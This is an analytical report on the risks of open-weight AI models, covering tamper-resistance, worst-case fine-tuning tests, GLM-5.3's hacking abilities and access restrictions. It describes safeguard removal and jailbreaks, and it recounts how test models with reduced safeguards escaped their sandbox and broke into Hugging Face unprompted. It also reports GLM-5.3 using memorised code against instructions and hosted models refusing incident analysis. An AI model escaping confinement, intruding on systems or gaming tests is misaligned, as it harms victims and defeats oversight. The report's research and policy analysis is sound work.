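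Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, including the 2024 method. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and modification. They counted a modification as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, since a model that complies with every request but has lost its general abilities poses little threat. For every model, at least one modification succeeded.

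Even careful developers can test a defence only against the attacks they think of, and it may not work against others. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) trained models to withstand one known way of removing refusals. Under that attack, the models still refused at least 89% of the time. But ordinary further training removed the refusals from all of them within eight steps, the smallest number tested. Proud and Fram work at Reflection, a start-up that develops open-weight models and would benefit from a working defence, so their negative results are credible.

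They also showed that a model can seem to have lost knowledge it still has. They trained two models to refuse geography questions, and to give a wrong answer if somebody removed the refusals. Both models refused all 159 test questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. The researchers then listed possible answers and asked whether each one was correct. When the right answer was on the list, the models favoured it about 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the unmodified model. A developer who asked only direct questions would have missed that the models still had most of this knowledge.

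Compression can undo unlearning too. Developers usually publish a model at lower precision than they trained it, and rounding its weights can erase small changes. In one of Proud and Fram's experiments, the saved files kept only about 14% to 43% of the effect measured during training. They also cite earlier work in which 4-bit quantisation brought back information that a model had supposedly unlearned. Redistributors often quantise models, so they could weaken such a safeguard accidentally. Developers should test both the file they will publish and the compressed versions people are likely to make from it.

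### Why attackers need only one method

Proud and Fram write the goal as two conditions. Suppose M(a, f) is the model's score on the dangerous ability after modification a, when a tester asks in format f. A safeguard succeeds if

the highest M(a, f), over every a an attacker can afford and every f, is at most τ

and the model's other abilities fall by no more than ε. Here τ is the most dangerous ability the developer will accept, and ε is the most damage to useful skills.

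The first condition depends on the highest score any attack achieves, so an average over many attacks is of little use. If a defence stops 99 attacks out of 100, the model is still as dangerous as the remaining attack makes it. The second condition rules out the easy solution of making the model useless for everything.

An open-weight developer also has to choose its defence before release, and attackers can then work on the file for years with methods invented after it came out.

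### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Biology is a good subject for filtering because detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens comes from a small share of documents and most users never need it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work best when developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for very narrow scientific topics, and for tendencies such as producing toxic text or agreeing to harmful requests.

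O'Brien and colleagues suggest that tendencies such as insulting people or agreeing to help with crimes don't depend on precise facts. A model can do either without having read any particular document, so there is no specific text to remove from the training data. In two studies they cite, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained with it.

Hacking requires some specialised knowledge, but much of it is programming. Finding a flaw to exploit takes the same skill as finding one to fix. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem for filtering. A developer could delete security manuals and reports of software flaws from the training data, but those also teach a model to write safer code.

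Proud and Fram's experiments show how hard it is to separate related skills after training. They tried to make a model with 8 billion weights forget the programming language Perl while keeping Python and Bash. When they changed every layer of the model, the share of Perl problems it solved fell from 46% to 11% in just six training steps, which left little chance to stop at the right moment. They tried to stop the training automatically in five later runs, but three damaged Bash before removing enough Perl. They then added Bash to the skills the training was supposed to protect, and all five new runs still damaged Bash first.

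Changing a single layer did less damage and left Python and Bash largely intact, but the model regained at least half of its lost Perl performance after training on eight examples. Removing a model's ability to attack computer systems while keeping its ability to defend them will probably be even harder than removing one programming language, since attack and defense use the same languages and often the same code.

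### OpenAI's worst-case test

Ordinary safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful questions, so they are of little use when anyone can remove the refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also tested the larger model by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a hypothetical attacker who has technical skill and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. For biology, they then gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist problems. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges, mostly from security competitions.

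They compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The specially trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of outside tests, the two were about equal. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and o3 did at least as well as gpt-oss on every test. No model could break into the simulated computer networks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came mainly from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and stopping too soon, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

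On one biology test, the version of gpt-oss meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version given extra training outscored human experts. A developer that tested only the release version would have learned almost nothing about what people could do with the model after downloading it.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most biology tests, at least one of these models already scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss meant for release. The specially trained version generally scored highest, though often by a small margin. OpenAI said its internal safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" level even after this training. These results contributed to the decision to release it.

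### What the test can and cannot bound

A test like this gives a minimum for how dangerous a model can become. If OpenAI's researchers had reached the "High" level, they would have proved that an attacker could too. Their failure proves less, because someone else may succeed with a better method. It is still good evidence about most attackers, since very few have OpenAI's money, staff and training software. It is weaker evidence about a government, or about anyone using the tools available two years later.

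OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they may have fallen short because their training sets were fairly small, they gave the model only basic tools, and they did not try to teach back the biology that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Relearning that biology might not have added much, though. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, and gpt-oss still did as well on biology as might be expected from its general ability. Casper and colleagues count this as a failure of filtering. It probably failed because half of the text was still there, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of it.

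The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness. OpenAI gave the special training only to its own model, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with the others and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. This makes the comparison more cautious. But OpenAI's researchers warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could together reach a dangerous level. A developer therefore also needs a limit that stays fixed when a competitor releases a stronger model.

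### Few developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most widely downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. For six, it mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None of the ten had documentation that mentioned training to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss's reported a test of what the model could do after harmful modification. The documentation for Alibaba's Qwen3 briefly mentioned training data, while that for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the safeguards in the review. Some developers may have done more than they reported.

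There are signs of change in China. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It treats testing a model under harmful fine-tuning as necessary before an open release. It also says developers should act at lower levels of dangerous ability than they would for a hosted model. The framework is voluntary. Published worst-case results for Z.ai's next GLM model would be the best evidence that the company takes it seriously, especially as GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's test tasks.

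Even a developer willing to build such safeguards has no agreed method to follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. Casper and colleagues add that private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. A worst-case test costs money and may delay a release, and most people choosing between two free models will take the more capable one.

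## How much harm do the copies add, and how much time does withholding buy?

By late August 2026, anyone could download a model that built working cyberattacks almost as often as one that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. Withholding Anthropic's model gave defenders about 143 days, during which they found more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities, though finding a vulnerability is only the first step in fixing it. Tests leave little doubt that downloadable models have become much better at hacking, but there is much less evidence of actual harm. More than a month after the downloadable model became available, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. The best-documented harm from open-weight models so far involves sexual images.

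### What a released model adds

Marginal risk is the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out how to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst starts with a specific threat, such as criminals finding flaws in software, and works out how much of it would happen without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst can then assess what open models add, how easily defenders could respond, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Showing that a model can write a fraudulent email doesn't establish a marginal risk, because criminals could already write such emails and spam filters block many of them, whether a person or a model wrote them.

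Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, partly because defenders can use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent, and saw no easy defence. Their judgement about vulnerabilities is now out of date. It was made in early 2024, when no AI model could build a sophisticated exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) on its own.

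People arguing about newer models often conflate what a model can do, whether it does so when asked, and how much harm people do with it. A model that can write an exploit, and does so when asked, may be helping a user test their own network. Nearly all the evidence about the most capable open-weight models concerns the first two, but harm also depends on who uses the models and how well the targets are defended.

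### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, the programme that later received Mythos 5. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication, calls Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

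On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai warned that the model was very good at this, and said it would therefore withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. During those two weeks, only selected security partners could use the model.

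*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as the reason for delaying a release of weights. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training is part of the weights.

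*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. Z.ai could not have adopted that policy and still published the weights.

### Fifty exploits against fifty-six

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) lists the main results of the tests of GLM-5.3 that Anthropic published on September 29. In one test, GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview had to build a complete exploit for a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). Chance could easily produce a gap of six, so the test doesn't show which model is better at this task.

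The other test had 100 tasks based on open-source projects. To succeed, a model had to take full control of which instructions a program runs. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic takes this to mean that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold, but the numbers are small. If 4% means four tasks, and GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are equally good, all four successes would still go to GLM-5.3 about 6% of the time by chance.

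A less formal experiment is more persuasive. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a local copy of a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour on the work themselves. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in open-weight rivals looking dangerous, so its results need outside confirmation. Some comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published its own assessment on September 17. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

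Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring an attack in several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In those three, GLM-5.3 used its access to one application to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed.

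The cheating happened in separate tests, in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. When told not to output remembered code, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used that code to reach the right answers.

A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version, which makes a planted flaw much easier to spot. Memory helps less with a flaw that nobody has found, because the remembered version contains it too. Irregular's finding is therefore a good reason to distrust high scores on tests with planted flaws, but it hardly affects the browser experiment. Irregular had also seen closed models recall original code, so memory may inflate the scores of both open and closed models.

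### What removing the safeguards adds

GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to stop it from helping with attacks. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on, although outsiders have found other jailbreaks that do. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 never refused a request. According to Vonk, removing its safeguards altogether would cost about $1,200.

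Earlier open-weight models were similar. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits, although the model seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had little trouble with refusals when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused, and the testers got round this by asking again.

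Publishing GLM-5.3 added a great deal to what people could download, and the copies with its safeguards removed added little more. A modified copy mainly saves the user from having to reword a request that the original refuses. Hugging Face took down one modified copy in October, but this can't have hindered attackers much, since they could still download the original.

The risk that safety-removed copies add depends on how good the original safeguards were. Removing them matters more for a capable model that refuses consistently, as gpt-oss did on one of OpenAI's biology tests. If developers improve the refusals in their open-weight models, modified copies will add more risk than they do now, even though the total risk may be lower.

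### What the 143 days were worth

Z.ai delayed the release of the weights by two weeks, to August 28, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai's delay accounts for about a tenth of that time.

Attackers did not all gain the ability on that date. AISI found a similar jump in hacking ability in GPT-5.5, another closed model from April, and in June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that people soon bypassed. Some attackers may therefore have had partial access to comparable abilities before August. Others would have needed weeks after the download to learn to use the model well. Anthropic also wouldn't have published Mythos Preview's weights. The realistic alternative was a hosted version behind filters, so withholding the model probably delayed attackers by less than the full 143 days.

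Defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That figure comes from an initial progress update, so the total by late August was probably higher. But finding a vulnerability protects nobody until the software's maintainers have confirmed it and written and released a fix, and users have installed it. If half of the 10,000 had been confirmed and fixed, and the fixes installed, by August 28, about 5,000 would still have been open when GLM-5.3 became available.

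The number of fixes would still overstate the benefit, because attackers might never have used many of the flaws. If defenders fixed 5,000 flaws and attackers with GLM-5.3 would have found and used one in ten, the head start would have prevented attacks through 500 of them. Both figures are hypothetical, but Anthropic could replace the first with a real one by publishing how many of the flaws now have fixes and how widely people have installed them.

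Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had discovered 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, about nine per project, and rated 1,097 of them medium to high severity. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the vulnerabilities may overlap with the Glasswing discoveries, but five months of work by selected defenders hadn't come close to clearing the stock of old flaws.

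GLM-5.3 also helps defenders, as the same numbers show. Alongside the model, Z.ai released OpenVuln, a service that uses it to scan code for vulnerabilities, according to an article on traeai. Software maintainers outside Project Glasswing could now run searches comparable to those of its members. Whether maintainers or attackers gain more depends largely on who acts first on the vulnerabilities the model finds.

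### Fixes that attackers can read

Attackers can also learn from the fixes. Firefox's source code is public, so when its maker, Mozilla, fixes a flaw, anyone can study the fix before users receive it. Turning a fix into an attack used to take considerable skill and time.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 turn Firefox's public security fixes into attacks. They gave the model up to 48 hours per Firefox version and only information that was public when that version came out. It compromised all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Visiting the attack page would have been enough for the exploit to read a file from a user's computer and send it to the attacker. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

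A beginner would probably have to spend more than that. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on those too.

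The experiment still changes how much a head start is worth. Firefox now releases updates weekly. A fix that becomes public just after one update may not ship for seven days, so an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has five days to use it. Defenders who found thousands of flaws with Mythos Preview have to publish thousands of fixes, and for open-source software each fix may show attackers where to look. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, but make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

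### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models a preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers can download anything similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this lag by matching an open-weight model with a closed one that performs about as well, then comparing their release dates.

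AISI used two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. The other uses simulated networks. In the one AISI describes in most detail, an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

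Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. The table compares these estimates with the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

| Basis of the estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
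| AISI's short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Barry's index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Release dates of models with similar results in Anthropic's tests | GLM-5.3 | just under 5 months |

The last two rows seem to conflict. Barry's estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's tests put it almost level with Mythos Preview. Both may be right, because Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests that skill, and beat Fable 5. On other security and coding tests it did worse than Western models, according to SC Media. A measure that combines several skills will show a longer lag than a test of the skill the developer concentrated on. Defenders should probably plan for the shorter lag, since an attacker needs only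 the skill the model is good at.

These lags also exclude the time a developer has a closed model before releasing it. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, so two models that score equally there may perform differently when attacking a real company.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected organisations in June. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent would be available to download between October 2026 and January 2027. AISI warns against such projections because open-weight developers may not reproduce the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has also criticised the assumption that the gap stays constant, according to a summary on the website 4o4-ai. The gap could widen if closed developers keep their lead in computing, or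 close if one of them publishes a leading model.

### The first month after release

In "The cyber risk discourse is broken", published on October 6, Lambert pointed out that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month and that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, despite Anthropic's warning. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models.

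This is evidence against the most alarming forecasts. If GLM-5.3 had enabled thousands of people to break into computers at once, security companies would probably have noticed the attacks within a month, even without knowing which model the attackers used. But it is weak evidence against slower or better-hidden harm. Intruders often stay inside a network undetected for weeks or months. Victims who find an intrusion may not announce it, and exploit code doesn't normally show which model wrote it.

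How much a month without reported attacks should reassure us depends on how likely we would be to hear of one. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack during the first month. If the public would learn of such an attack and its connection to the model 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 17%. If the public would learn of it only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. The 10% figure seems closer to the truth for a model running on private hardware.

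Misuse of hosted models is better documented because their providers can see it. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two Anthropic reports on people who used AI agents to carry out intrusions, including an espionage campaign. Nobody could write such a report about a copy of GLM-5.3 on a criminal's own server, so comparing published incidents will make open-weight models look safer than they are.

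Lambert's article was about what people are known to have done. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks, published three weeks later, don't refute it because they show what somebody could have done to Firefox users that autumn. Fasano and colleagues likewise found greater ability and weak refusals. Their inference that malicious people can do significantly more as a result is reasonable, but it forecasts harm rather than documenting it.

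### Who gains from the copies?

A released model adds least for people who could already do the work. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that, without using such models, researchers can find many of the flaws that Mythos finds. Government hackers have their own staff and tools. Woodward, discussing the copies on Hugging Face, pointed out that a skilled criminal gang can strip a model's safeguards without waiting for a hobbyist to upload a modified version.

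Mass distribution makes models without safeguards available to people who have the motive to misuse them but lack either the hacking skill or the knowledge to modify a model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that security researchers were worried about this because GLM-5.2 made advanced hacking abilities much cheaper. Saxe expects criminal groups to gain the most from models that help with many stages of a crime, since few groups are held back by a single task. A small group could supervise AI agents that break into a network, stay there and spread, with no provider monitoring their use.

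In the earlier article that 4o4-ai summarises, Lambert objects that downloading the weights isn't enough, because using them well takes computing power and additional software. This limits what a casual user can do with a large model, but much less than it might seem, because attackers can pay a company that already runs the model. Epoch AI's researchers did so and met no refusals or safeguards from any provider, including Z.ai. They presented the task as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. Prices are also falling. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

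Most of the available evidence on language models with their safeguards removed concerns preparation for misuse. Between 6% and 25% of the applications that researchers found on GitHub were malicious, depending on the definition, but the existence of a program built for fraud doesn't show that it defrauded anyone. Small frauds may be the hardest harm to measure, because a victim who receives a convincing message can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone whether that model had its safeguards removed.

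A column in Lawfare concluded in June that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was an "unwinnable battle", and that governments should concentrate on securing their own and companies' systems. That advice makes sense for hacking, where a software update can protect people even from an attacker with an excellent model. It is less useful for harms that have no comparable fix.

Sexual images are the clearest case of added harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that it had found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in one month and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make such images offline. The celebrity models on Civitai and the undressing sites that San Francisco sued show the same pattern with adult victims. The marginal risk is easier to establish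 than for hacking because making a realistic image of a particular person used to take skill and time, the model removes the need for both, and the image is itself the harm. These images also tend to come to light because people share them.

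## What do access restrictions cost?

Access restrictions mostly burden people with good reasons to use AI models. When Hugging Face was investigating a break-in in July 2026, leading hosted models refused to read the attack records, so its staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Verified access for security teams should prevent many such refusals, but it helps only those who qualify and apply in time. Other harms are harder to establish. The trend cited as evidence that June's suspension of Fable 5 drove users to Chinese models began long before the suspension. There is also little evidence of what people would lose without models whose safeguards have been removed.

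### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack began while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, and ran them on isolated virtual computers that could reach only an internal service for installing software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models found flaws in that service, used it to get onto the internet, and looked for answers to the tasks, all without a human telling them to. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

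On July 10, one of the agents found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. Over the next two days, agents used previously unknown flaws in the way Hugging Face processes datasets to run their own code on its servers, then spread to several groups of machines inside the company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected its own models to the attack on July 20 and said so the next day.

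Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff analyzed a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched. They first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

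Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and The Stack notes that the company did not say which hosted models had refused. But OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies made contact. The refusals are also plausible, because Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warns ordinary customers that the company's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

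Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that a US ban on Chinese models would have left the company with only the hosted models that refused. This is a little too strong, since American open-weight models such as gpt-oss would still have been available, though they were probably less capable. Staff could also have read the log by other, slower means. Without a suitable model, they would probably have been delayed by days, during which stolen credentials might have stayed in use.

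OpenAI had kept the attacking model's weights private and the attack happened anyway, so the case doesn't show that closed models are safer. But OpenAI could then deactivate, encrypt and restrict access to the model, which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

### Why a filter blocks investigators

An investigator studying a break-in gives the model the intruder's commands and malicious code and asks what they do. An attacker whose code isn't working might send the same text with the same question. As with hired security testers, the text doesn't show who is asking or why, and an attacker can give the same explanation an investigator would.

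Providers also set their filters to block doubtful requests, as Anthropic does with its safety margin. Since most people asking about malicious code are not criminals, most of the people blocked by even an accurate filter will be legitimate users. Suppose 10,000 people ask, and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that stops 99% of the attackers and wrongly blocks 5% of everyone else will block 99 attackers and 495 legitimate users, so five out of six people it blocks are legitimate. Filters probably block well over 5% of investigators, because their requests contain real attacks.

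### A model of one's own, or verified access?

Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own machines before an attack, but said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for security chiefs, argued in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, that a tested model is a fallback but an exception process is not.

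OpenAI drew a different lesson and added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which gives approved security teams models that refuse fewer requests. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, advises teams to get approval before they need access. According to CyberScoop, one of the programme's models, Daybreak Blue, has weaker safeguards than OpenAI's other commercial models and is meant for tasks such as incident response and malware analysis.

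Companies need to apply for verified access before an attack, because Anthropic aims to answer applications to its own programme within seven business days, and the Hugging Face intrusion lasted only about four days in all. Verified access also means sending the attack records to another company, and Anthropic normally requires customers in the programme to let it retain their data to watch for misuse. A company whose stolen passwords are in those records may prefer to keep them on its own systems.

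Running a model locally has its own difficulties. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 at about 753 billion parameters, which would take roughly 377 GB of memory even at 4 bits each. Hugging Face had suitable servers, but a small business probably has neither the servers nor anyone to set up the model during an attack. It may do better with a security firm that already has verified access. In August, OpenAI announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that it would supply its models through such firms.

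### What people use safety-removed models for

The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence for the value of open weights than for the value of models with their safeguards removed. Hugging Face named Z.ai's own version of GLM-5.2 and mentioned no modification. Investigators didn't need a modified version in July, since the published model had refused none of SaferAI's offensive-security tasks. They may need one if future open-weight models refuse as consistently as Claude does.

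Security testing is the best-supported use of models with their safeguards removed. Testers need working attack code to check whether a fix holds, and the filters on hosted models often block requests for it. Security tools make up 16% of the applications that 10a Labs found running on these models, although some of those tools were built for crime. It is unknown how many of them would work just as well with an unmodified open-weight model.

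Researchers who study safeguards need to remove them to see how they fail. Andrew Arditi's work in 2024 helped explain how models refuse requests, but it also underlies a common way of removing refusals, and Arditi told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about the results. Researchers can make their own copies without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so this research depends much more on open base models than on public copies with the safeguards already removed. Restricting the base models would therefore do more damage to it than restricting those copies. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined papers that use several families of language models, and found open-weight families in 87.2% of those from 2026 and Alibaba's Qwen in 62.1%. Many of these papers compare a long list of models, so a ban on Qwen wouldn't have stopped every paper that used it, but it would have removed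 the family that researchers most often compare with others.

Writers of crime or sexual fiction may want a model that doesn't refuse dark material. The popularity of a role-play service that Lin and colleagues examined is evidence of this demand. People disagree about whether this use is legitimate, and the same researchers classed some role-play and storytelling applications as malicious. Much of the material would be legal for adults in many countries, but some would not.

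There is evidence that hosted models have blocked too many medical queries. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, and it removed most of those blocks two months later. This doesn't show that doctors or patients get better answers from a model with its safeguards removed. Such a model may be less accurate than the original and is usually much smaller than Fable 5.

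Some refusals also protect governments more than the public, such as a refusal to praise Taiwan's sovereignty. Someone outside China who removes that refusal harms nobody, but the usual methods also remove the refusal to help with fraud. A developer could meet much of the harmless demand for modified models by publishing a model that refuses fewer requests.

### Did the June suspension send users to China?

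Opponents of restrictions often argue that users will move to a supplier the restricting government can't control. The government would then lose both the customers and its influence over how they use AI.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, give the suspension of Fable 5 as an example. They write that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen the day after that. They consider both releases responses to the American order. Z.ai certainly took advantage of the suspension. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes the company's statement that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Z.ai's shares rose by over 30% the following Monday.

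But nobody trains a large model overnight, so the order could have affected when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and how it advertised the model, but not whether the model existed. The date is also uncertain. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, puts the announcement on June 16 and the release of the weights on June 17. Z.ai may have announced the model in stages.

The same post uses data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, to argue that GLM took Anthropic's customers. It gives weekly shares for eight companies, five of them Chinese. Adding those five together produces a different picture:

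| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai | Four other Chinese companies | All five Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 (suspension on the 12th) | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 59.1% | 65.8% |

The combined Chinese share fell slightly over the month. Z.ai's gain was smaller than the other Chinese companies' loss, so it may have come mostly from them. The weekly table also overstates that gain, because it shows Z.ai at zero in early June, when the post's daily figures show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2% of the total. Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points from its peak, but that peak came in the week it launched Fable 5.

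Chinese models had been gaining for well over a year. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, found that Chinese open models had as little as 1.2% of weekly use in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) reports that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in downloads by August 2025. Price is a likely reason. Gordon reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5. American models' share of OpenRouter traffic fell from roughly 70% to about 30% in a year, which an August commentary in Fortune (2026) attributes to price and performance.

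OpenRouter's customers are a poor sample of all users, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Many companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI and don't appear in its figures. OpenRouter could test the displacement claim by taking the accounts that used Fable 5 on June 11 and checking which models they used the following week and after Fable 5 returned in July.

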